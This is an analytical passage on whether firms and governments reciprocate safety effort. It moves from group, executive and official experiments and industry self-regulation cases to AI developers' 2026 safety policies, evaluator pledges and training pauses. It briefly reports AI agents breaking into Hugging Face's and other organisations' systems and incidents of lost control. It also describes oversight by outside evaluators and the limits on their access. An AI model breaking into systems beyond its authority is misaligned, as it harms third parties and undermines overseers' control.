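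## Whether firms and states behave as individuals do

Nearly all the players discussed so far were individuals, mostly students, who decided alone and risked money the experimenter had just given them. In a company or a government, several people usually decide together. They have often spent years working their way into their posts, and the money belongs to shareholders or taxpayers. Each of these differences could weaken or strengthen reciprocity.

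Organisations may also reciprocate for other reasons. A company that matches a rival's delay may want to do its part, but it may also have calculated that delaying is in its interest, perhaps because it keeps regulators away. The two motives can produce the same conduct for years and then lead to different conduct when circumstances change.

### Groups as players

*Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) pooled 130 comparisons of how two individuals and two groups play a game in which the two sides' interests partly conflict. Groups were generally more competitive than individuals. The difference was larger when group members made a joint decision, when participants could talk freely and when the conflict of interest was severe, conditions that largely apply to competing AI companies.

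Wildschut and colleagues attribute the difference to groups' greater fear of the other side and greater greed. One of their results supports the greed explanation in particular. The gap between groups and individuals was larger when the experimenters made the opponent cooperate every time than when they made it reciprocate. Fear can hardly explain this, because an opponent who always cooperates is harmless. But a group can also exploit such an opponent without retaliation, whereas an opponent who reciprocates soon retaliates. So groups seem to cooperate partly out of calculation. A developer that kept up its safety effort whatever its rivals did would give a calculating rival little reason to follow.

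Groups can also show a wish to reciprocate. In *Are dyads conditionally cooperative?* (Morone and Temerario, 2016), 32 pairs of students in Bari played the standard game once and filled in a joint contribution table. Each pair counted as one player and had 20 tokens to divide.

| | Pairs in Bari | Individuals in Fischbacher and colleagues' experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 34% | 50% |
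| Free riders | 19% | 30% |
| Hump-shaped | 22% | 14% |
| No clear pattern | 25% | 7% |

No pair matched the others' average exactly in every row. With so few pairs, the true share of conditional cooperators could plausibly be between 20 and 52 percent, and the share of free riders between 9 and 35 percent. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether pairs are less cooperative than individuals or equally cooperative. Morone and Temerario did not test individuals in Bari, so any difference could also come from the kind of student they recruited.

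A pair has to settle on one table even if its members disagree. If 55 percent of people are conditional cooperators and 23 percent are free riders, as in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment, two people drawn at random are both conditional cooperators 30 percent of the time and both free riders 5 percent of the time. In Bari, 19 percent of the pairs were free riders. Some free riders may have persuaded their partners to free ride, but the Bari students were studying economics and marketing, and more than 23 percent of them may have been free riders before they were paired.

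As with individuals, a rising schedule could reflect either a wish to match the others or a misunderstanding of the game. Morone and Temerario had expected groups to play more selfishly, because in earlier experiments groups came closer than individuals to the selfish prediction in several other games, including bargaining games and auctions.

In another study, *Teams in a public goods experiment with punishment*, Auerswald, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) found that teams contributed more than individuals, punished less and earned more. A team that expects to be fined for contributing too little has a selfish reason to contribute, so this result is weaker evidence that teams want to do their part. Together, the experiments give no simple rule for predicting how groups behave from how individuals do. Student teams also lack many features of a company, such as a chief executive who can overrule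 everyone else.

### Chief executives

Chief executives might be unusually selfish, or they might have learned that trusting others is profitable. In *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives*, Fehr and List (2004) tested this with 76 chief executives of Costa Rican coffee mills, recruited through their industry's annual conference, and 126 students. Both groups played a single round of the trust game with anonymous partners. Each player started with 10 units of money, the experimenters tripled whatever the first player sent, and a selfish partner would return none of it.

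| | Executives | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Amount sent, out of 10 | 5.9 | 4.0 |
| Share of the tripled amount returned | 44% | 32% |
| First player's earnings | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| Second player's earnings | 20.1 | 17.5 |

Executives also returned more than students who had received similar amounts. Since the executives could expect nothing in exchange, this is good evidence that many of them wanted to repay trust. It is weaker evidence that running a company makes people trustworthy, because the executives were also older, richer and more often male than the students. They also knew that their partner came from the same trade, where rivals may feel some loyalty to each other. But nobody in this game could take a partner's customers by letting the partner down.

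In a second version, the first player could threaten a fine of 4 units if the partner returned less than a stated amount.

| Executives only | Share returned | First player's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| No fine available | 44% | 11.8 |
| Fine available but not threatened | 61% | 16.5 |
| Fine threatened | 33% | 10.0 |

On average, the executives who threatened a fine ended up with the same amount as if they had sent nothing. Partners of the executives who didn't threaten a fine returned more, even after Fehr and List controlled for the larger amounts those executives had sent. Yet 23 of the 38 executives made the threat, as did 50 of the 63 students.

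The fine worked so badly partly because it was too small to enforce the demand that came with it. Executives who threatened it sent 6.5 units on average, which became 19.5, and asked for about two thirds of that back, or 13. A selfish partner would rather pay a fine of 4 than return 13, and partners who might have returned a good deal seem to have taken the threat as a sign of distrust. A larger fine might have worked better. Still, executives responded to how their partner had treated them as well as to the money, and a model that treats companies as purely calculating would leave that out.

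### Officials and business strategists

In *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining*, LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues (2014) studied 102 Americans with an average of 21 years' experience. Sixty-seven had held senior government posts (some as members of Congress), 27 were senior strategists in companies, and the rest worked for policy organisations. They played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the proposal. According to *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?*, the average offer in such experiments is usually between 40 and 50 percent of the sum, and people reject offers of 20 percent or less more than half the time.

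The sum here was a $100 lottery prize. On average, the elites offered $43 and demanded at least $31, while a comparison group of 132 students offered $39 and demanded $25. Someone who demands $31 would turn down $30 to deny the other player $70.

It was surprising that the elites demanded more than the students, because the elites were more patient and better at anticipating what others would do, and people with either trait tended to demand less. But the longer the elites had been in their jobs, the more they offered and demanded. They may have learned to bargain like this, or people who already did may have been more likely to reach senior posts.

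It is less clear that they wanted to be fair. LeVeck and colleagues mention spite as another possible reason for rejecting a low offer, and cite research that found no link between such rejections and generosity in other games. A high demand also carries little risk when offers average $43, since it will seldom lead to a rejection. The experiment shows that senior officials may refuse a deal that would leave them better off if they think the other side is taking too much. It does not show that they would repay a generous step with one of their own, which is also part of reciprocity.

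Who holds a post may matter as much as the post itself. In a related experiment, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues found (*Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*) that more patient people were more likely to favour treaties with many member countries.

### When more is at stake

The executives earned about $65 each, and the officials and strategists bargained over a chance of winning $100. They might be less willing to give up money if the sums were large. Fehr and List made each unit worth $2 to executives and 20 cents to students to allow for their different incomes, so their experiment doesn't show whether a difference between the two groups came from the stakes or the players.

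The evidence on stakes differs by game. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) offered people in India up to 20,000 rupees. Players were less likely to reject the same unequal split when the sum was larger, and rejections almost disappeared at the highest stakes. The refusals that LeVeck and colleagues observed might therefore be rarer in a negotiation where both sides had a great deal to lose. But in *Does stake size matter for cooperation and punishment?*, Kocher, Martinsson and Visser (2008) found that larger stakes had no significant effect on contributions in a public goods game.

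If every token in the standard game becomes worth ten times as much, a player gains ten times as much by keeping one and the others lose ten times as much, so the balance between selfishness and concern for others may stay about the same. But a company's decision about safety isn't always a scaled-up version of the game, because a company that delays a product for too long may run out of money.

### Shareholders and voters

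The executives and officials in these experiments played for themselves. At work they spend other people's money. That may make them more generous, because they don't bear the cost themselves, or less generous, because shareholders or voters can remove them.

Directors usually have wide discretion over how to serve a company's long-term interests, so they can defend a costly safety measure by pointing to the company's reputation or the risk of lawsuits. It is harder to defend the measure solely as a fair response to a rival that has done its part. Directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, have more room to do so because they must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Even so, shareholders elect the board in most companies, and managers have good reason to present reciprocity as serving the company's interests, whatever their own motives.

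Some shareholders should want more safety effort than their company's own profits would justify. Suppose an investment fund owns a tenth of each of the four players in the standard game. When a player contributes a token, the fund loses 0.1 tokens through that player and gains 0.16 through its shares in all four. The fund would therefore want every player to contribute everything, even though each player loses on its own contribution. This depends on the fund owning shares in all the rivals and on managers acting on its wishes.

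Answering to others can also help or hinder agreements between elected leaders. *Reelection and Renegotiation* (2016) analyses governments that sign an agreement knowing that one of them may lose office before they renegotiate it, and finds that this threat helps the negotiations in some circumstances and makes them fail in others. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) compares hawks, leaders who take a hard line abroad, with doves. Hawks can more credibly threaten to walk away from a later renegotiation. If voters choose with future negotiations in mind, this advantage can lead a hawk to reject a current deal that would benefit both countries.

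Both are mathematical models that assume leaders calculate, so neither is evidence that real leaders do. But the models suggest why a government might not reciprocate another country's step even if its leader thought doing so would be fair and useful.

### The chemical industry's promise

Outside the laboratory, companies have sometimes agreed to improve safety together. The best-studied case followed the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, where an accident at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole American chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 percent. In 1989 its trade association, whose roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, launched a programme called Responsible Care and made participation a condition of membership.

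*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required members to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. Nobody else had to check the report, and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

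To find out whether the programme worked, King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each company's emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than expected for their type were more likely to be members. After 1990, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members in one analysis, and in another the rates were not significantly different. Emissions in the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members, rather than members, sped up their reductions after the programme began, perhaps because it drew attention to them.

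Companies choose whether to join, which makes this comparison difficult. If companies that find it hard to cut pollution join to get help, the programme will look less effective than it is. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger add that King and Lenox's second analysis relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Their own study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used circumstances at a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. For instance, local pressure in New Jersey might make a company more likely to join, but it should not by itself change how much the company's plant in Louisiana pollutes.

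They too found that membership did not reduce pollution, and in several versions of the analysis it raised toxic air pollution relative to plant size by 7 to 9 percent. Their conclusion depends heavily on the correction for which companies joined. In the uncorrected figures, this pollution relative to plant size fell by 11.8 percent a year at members' plants between 1990 and 2000, and by only 2.6 percent elsewhere. The method also assumes that what a company learns in New Jersey does not help it in Louisiana. If it does help, the programme should look better than it was, so this weakness would not explain the disappointing result.

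Companies that did little may still have been willing to reciprocate. A manager who would gladly have cut emissions if the other members did so might have done little after concluding that they were not trying, since conditional cooperators with low expectations behave like free riders. The case is better evidence about promises than about willingness to reciprocate. Many companies joined when joining required little of them, and joining did not lead them to make more effort than companies outside.

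The chemical companies probably joined for calculated reasons. Jennifer Nash points out that trade associations have imposed environmental codes in industries that the public or the government distrusts. Larger and better-known companies, which had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation, were also more likely to be members.

### Inspections among nuclear operators

The American nuclear industry had gone further after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. A panel set up by President Carter recommended a new body to promote safety (Claims Journal, 2010), and the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute sends its own staff and employees of other operators to inspect each plant.

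| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear operators' institute |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses a company | The company itself | Inspectors from the institute and other operators |
| What happens after a poor assessment | Offers of help | Pressure on the company's board, and effects on its insurance |
| Link with the regulator | No routine checks by outsiders | The institute twice passed its findings on |

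King and Lenox report that the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered a plant to shut down after one of those two disclosures. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some operators challenged the inspectors during the first five years, and the industry's senior executives responded by giving the institute more authority. The inspection reports remain confidential, so operators can be frank with each other without informing the public.

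In *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees describes the result as a surprising success. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the inspections, because government rules also became stricter after the accident. In 2009 an industry representative told the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee that radiation from American commercial nuclear plants had not injured any member of the public in over 50 years. That record includes more than 20 years before the institute existed, so it cannot show what the institute added.

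The operators had good selfish reasons to take part. Another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every plant in the country. Most operators were also regional monopolies then, so one that spent more on safety did not lose customers to one that spent less. AI companies share the risk of a public backlash to some extent, but they compete for customers. The arrangement is also less secure when newcomers don't feel bound by it. In April 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported that several nuclear start-ups were balking at joining.

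In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King later argued that effective programmes of this kind rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often on outsiders who check compliance. Responsible Care introduced outside certification after 2002. Companies can therefore make real efforts together, but in these examples they do so where someone can check on them and penalise neglect.

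### Two steps between Washington and Moscow

States have occasionally made a concession first and waited to see whether a rival would follow. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. On 5 October, Mikhail Gorbachev announced very similar cuts and added a one-year halt to nuclear tests. The two governments had not negotiated a treaty on these cuts, and neither could inspect what the other did.

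Six years earlier, Gorbachev had made the first move. The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons on 6 August 1985 and offered to continue the halt if the United States joined. The Reagan administration declined, arguing that the Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests, that the United States still needed to test its own weapons, and that it could not reliably detect Soviet cheating. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the halt, which the Soviet Union extended several times before it resumed testing in February 1987.

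The difference is probably due mostly to what each side stood to lose. By 1991 the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, had dissolved, and many American short-range weapons in Europe no longer had a plausible target. The American government also feared that the Soviet government would lose control of thousands of small warheads as the country broke up, and Gorbachev had the same worry after hard-liners tried to overthrow him in August. Both governments therefore had reasons to want these weapons gone even if the other kept its own. In 1985, the American government would have had to give up tests it considered valuable.

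In terms of the public goods game, the return on the 1991 cuts was high, perhaps above 1 for each side. If so, there was no dilemma, because each side would have gained from its own cuts even if the other had made none. Still, Gorbachev announced his cuts only eight days after Bush and followed Bush's list closely, so the American step almost certainly affected what he did and when. It may have helped him overcome objections from his own generals, who could no longer say that the cuts were one-sided.

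Concern about cheating cannot fully explain what happened in 1985, since the 1991 exchange went ahead without inspections. Such concern may matter more when a country values what it gives up. Without inspections, American officials also later doubted that Russia had carried out all of its promised cuts, and they had no agreed way to check.

Two cases are too few to show how often states reciprocate, and these two differ in almost everything, including the leaders and the relations between the countries. They are more useful as a warning against inferring motives from conduct. A historian who knew only the dates of the 1991 events might think one government was returning the other's goodwill, although calculation would explain nearly everything both governments did.

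Goodwill may still affect diplomacy. *Fair is Fair* (2015) combines a laboratory bargaining experiment with archival research on negotiations between Britain, France and Germany after the First World War. Its premise is that people differ in how much they care about others' outcomes. If so, a government might respond differently to a rival's concession after changing its foreign minister.

### What voters want from their government

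A government may also reciprocate because its voters insist on it. Tingley and Tomz (2014), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries to find out whether they wanted their country's efforts to depend on what others did. Respondents showed little enthusiasm for a policy of limiting fossil fuels if, and only if, other countries did the same. They were more willing to support imposing economic sanctions on polluting countries and shaming them in international meetings, especially when those countries were breaking a treaty.

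On this evidence, voters mostly seem to judge what their own country should do on its merits, whereas the average student in the experiments contributes more when others do. Voters would rather penalise a country that does too little than copy it. This helps a government that wants to act first, because fewer voters would object that other countries were doing nothing. But another country's effort would also do less to make voters demand more from their own government.

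People give up nothing by answering a survey, and they may find it easier to support effort in principle than to pay higher fuel prices while other countries pay less. Their support for sanctions also doesn't show their motive, since some may want to punish unfairness and others may simply expect sanctions to work. Climate change had been a familiar issue for decades when people answered these questions, whereas few voters have settled views on how much testing an AI model needs.

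### When the motive matters

A company's motive may not matter if we only want to predict whether it will match its rival next month. Suppose one developer delays a release by ten weeks, and its competitor does the same because it fears that regulators will single it out otherwise. A competitor motivated only by fairness would also have delayed.

If the regulators lost interest, the fearful competitor would stop delaying, while the fair-minded one would continue as long as the first developer did. If it emerged that the first developer had delayed only because its model was not ready, the fair-minded competitor would no longer feel that it owed anything, but the fearful one would still worry about the regulators.

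The motive also affects what might strengthen cooperation. A calculating company will respond to a large enough fine or increase in its insurance premium. A company whose managers want to do their part may respond badly to a small fine, as the coffee executives did. A government that does not know which kind of company it faces could set penalties high enough to make cooperating cheaper than not cooperating, and put them in a law that applies to everyone, so that no company has reason to take them as a personal insult.

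Companies that match each other for gain also need not show the gradual decline that partial matching produces. They could keep up the same effort for years and then abandon it within a week if they stopped gaining from it.

Self-interest explains most of the evidence from organisations at least as well as a wish to reciprocate does, even though the people who run them often have such a wish. The fourth premise, that firms and states respond to one another as individuals do, is therefore doubtful as it stands. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that organisations can reciprocate when it serves their interests, and that their leaders' sense of fairness may decide the matter when they would give up little by doing so. We can't predict how many weeks of testing a company would add from the average student's contribution table. We would have to know what the company would give up by matching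 others and what it expects to gain.

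## How AI developers and governments have responded to each other's safety steps

On 12 September 2026, the head of Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company, and the head of OpenAI made the same promise later that day. A company gives up little by answering one promise with another, so this exchange is only weak evidence of reciprocity. To judge a case like this, we need to know whether the rival could see the first step, and whether its response was of the same kind, required the rival to give something up, and was carried out. Even then, the rival may have acted for reasons of its own.

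### Conditions in the companies' own policies

Some developers have said in advance how their safety efforts will depend on their rivals'. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whether or not its competitors did the same. But it warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

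Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this had not yet happened. So it weakened its commitment based on what it expected rivals to do, much as a conditional cooperator who expects others to give little gives little in the first round.

Cost may also have played a part. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes a second justification for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability could have forced Anthropic to pay for very expensive safeguards or even to pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare this. A company that simply found its promise too expensive would have made the same change.

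An appendix to the policy lists three commitments that depend on competitors:

| If Anthropic has good evidence that | It promises to | Will it delay its own work? |
|---|---|---|
| It is ahead, and no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction | Yes, until it has done so |
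| One competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automating research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

The second commitment is a written form of conditional cooperation. In the contribution tables, the typical student responded to the average contribution of the others, whereas Anthropic would respond to the least careful of its capable competitors. If it had five such competitors, and each independently had a 90 percent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five met it would be only 59 percent. Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they had met it.

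This commitment suits weakest-link dangers, such as the misuse of models to build weapons, better than accidents whose damage adds up. If every developer made only this commitment, they could all stay at a low level of safety, each waiting for the others. The first commitment partly addresses this by obliging Anthropic to act alone when a lead allows it to be cautious.

Anthropic (2026) has since clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. It could therefore pause even if its rivals have not, but they cannot rely on it to do so.

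In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, its policy on the most serious AI risks. OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause.

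These conditions prevent OpenAI from just copying a careless rival, but the condition about overall risk may not restrain it much. Once criminals can get dangerous help from one unguarded model, a second adds less danger than the first did. The rival's lack of safeguards would therefore make it easier for OpenAI to argue that relaxing its own rules did little harm.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described the safety of advanced AI as a global public good. It said that its decision to adopt the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

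A company can apply conditions like these fairly only if it knows what safeguards its rivals have. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack this information and have to use its judgment. It hopes developers will invest in "legible demonstrations" of their safety work.

### One pledge and its match

Outside evaluators could provide some of that information. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every leading AI company give a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for its rivals. His other two steps required agreement from others: common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an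 understanding with authoritarian governments.

After Anthropic publicly promised to have evaluators with employee-like access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that this was a good idea and that OpenAI would have them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. His public promise matched Anthropic's almost word for word, but neither company had yet had to give anything up.

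Other companies responded differently. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. A company can evidently take safety measures itself while rejecting a joint effort with its rivals.

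The September pledges left open what employee-like access would mean. Within a week, more than 100 researchers and others had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories wanted evaluators to have full control over what they wrote, no significant business with the company beyond the evaluation, and no payment that depended on the findings. Apollo Research, which later became an evaluator, warned in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the idea might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

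On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

When parties sign an accord together, none has to risk going first, but nobody can tell who was responding to whom, so the signatures provide little evidence of reciprocity. The accord also set a lower standard than the September pledges. A company could meet its commitment to the White House by admitting outside evaluators on narrow terms, without giving any of them employee-level access.

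### What the evaluators were allowed to see

Anthropic began to carry out its promise about five weeks after making it. On 15 October, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

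OpenAI took about nine weeks. On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations, on different terms:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI approves which staff the evaluators may interview, and can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property |
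| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | The assessment covers one training run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The results are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

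OpenAI is giving the outside evaluators Apollo and METR access to much more than a system card reveals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, including a list of questions it could not answer. METR can set its own priorities within the training run. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

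Mowshowitz nevertheless concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's commitment. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another safety group, who said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. An employee may also find it hard to warn Apollo about a problem confidentially. If someone OpenAI has not approved approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve the company before having a substantive conversation.

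Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can say that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. Rivals would then know about the refusal, but they would still have to guess why OpenAI refused.

The METR assessment is narrower than METR had asked for. OpenAI acknowledged this in a footnote to its announcement, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). In October METR had written that evaluators should ideally have access to computer code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions.

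OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees OpenAI has not already approved. The November agreements are a first phase, so Altman could still keep his promise in full.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI are both giving evaluators less access than they promised, because both have valuable intellectual property to protect. If so, OpenAI partly matched a step that was itself smaller than Anthropic had announced, and a rival that judged by promises alone would overestimate how much access either company gives.

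The evaluations take staff time and risk leaking trade secrets. But a company can admit evaluators without delaying a product, so even if every company did so, that would tell us little about whether companies would match a slowdown. The evaluations are also unlikely to trigger Anthropic's second commitment, because a report on one training run could not show that OpenAI had contained all catastrophic risk, and the commitment requires evidence about every capable competitor.

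### Why OpenAI may have followed

Anthropic's announcement very likely influenced Altman's promise, given the promise's timing and wording. Without the announcement, he might have offered evaluators later or on other terms. It is less clear whether OpenAI wanted to do its part because Anthropic had done so.

OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to invite scrutiny. In July its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Weeks before Amodei's essay, three outside researchers, two of them from METR, had spent six days on site investigating the break-in. California's attorney general sued OpenAI around the time of the November announcement and spoke of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

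When OpenAI announced the four evaluators, it said the assessments supported its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's September promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concludes that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, while Mowshowitz says nobody was forcing it to do anything. He is right that the law didn't require the assessments, but a company facing a lawsuit and hostile public opinion can have good reasons to act before the law requires it.

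Amodei expects rivals to follow for competitive reasons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives recruitment as an example. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says other companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

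In public goods game terms, an advantage in recruitment raises a company's marginal return on a safety practice, perhaps above 1. Amodei gives no figures, however, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices because they want the job. Recruitment would also give a company more reason to adopt practices that recruits can see and admire than a costly security measure it had to keep secret.

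Anthropic's first step may also have been partly selfish. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. A slowdown that applied to everyone could have protected Anthropic's lead. A rival that suspected this would have less reason to reciprocate, even if Amodei's concern was genuine.

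### Pauses that followed accidents

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in the summer of 2026, and each had its own reason to stop. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, so the dates alone don't show that Anthropic was following OpenAI.

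OpenAI announced another pause in late September, about two weeks after Amodei's essay. This pause too followed worrying behavior by OpenAI's own agents. These pauses show that companies will interrupt valuable work when their own systems alarm them, but not that they will do so because a rival has.

One company's accident can still make another more careful. Amodei urged all leading developers to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to them. A company that took this advice would be learning from a rival's failure rather than reciprocating a rival's sacrifice. Followers in some experiments similarly learn from a leader's contribution that a project is worth paying for.

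### A delay without an accident

Anthropic's next step is a better test of reciprocity. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, in The Straits Times, quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay. He said the time had helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

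As part of the delay, Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, most of them from teams that train and run its models, and was transferring more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Smaller research projects continued.

Rivals cannot easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. It still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had already told prospective investors in October that it had delayed the training by more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

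It is harder to tell how much the delay hurt Anthropic. In the prospectus, the company warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, but it still released new models in September and November. Its shares rose by 7 or 8 percent on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay.

Anthropic also announced that after training a model more capable than any previous model, it would wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. The wait is meant to slow the process in which each generation of AI helps build the next. Amodei wants a law requiring all leading developers to wait 60 to 90 days.

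Anthropic will wait two weeks on its own, and supports a wait four to six times as long if its rivals have to wait too. This difference fits conditional cooperation, but self-interest explains it equally well, because a company doesn't fall behind its rivals if they all have to wait.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would then add 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under the proposed law. The 84-day figure also depends on Anthropic's own judgment of which research counts as safety work.

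If OpenAI or Google announced a similar delay that outsiders could confirm, it would be much stronger evidence of reciprocity than the evaluator pledges are. Rivals had barely had time to respond by early December.

### Washington and Beijing

Governments were less receptive than the companies to a slowdown. Alberto reports in the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". On the day he signed the White House accord, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. He was willing to endorse outside checks on American companies, but not to ask them to slow down.

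The Chinese reaction was also hostile. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, which described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Whatever Amodei intended, an equal slowdown would affect the two countries differently. In the race experiment, if both players chose Safe from some point on, whoever was already half a step ahead would finish first, and the player behind would give up the chance to catch up.

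Amodei also wants the United States to keep its restrictions on exports to China while the two countries coordinate on safety. If China could not get those restrictions eased by slowing down, the United States would have to offer something else, or China would have to fear an accident enough to slow down anyway.

In late September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced that the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on advanced AI. Both agreed at the same time, so neither was responding to a sacrifice by the other. Selfish governments would also have reason to set up such a channel, because talking requires little sacrifice and each government gains from early warning of an accident that could spread across borders.

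The channel could still affect safety effort later. If one government reported that an AI system had escaped its developer's control, the other might order stricter tests at home. It would be responding to news of the danger, and might order the tests even if the first government had made no safety effort.
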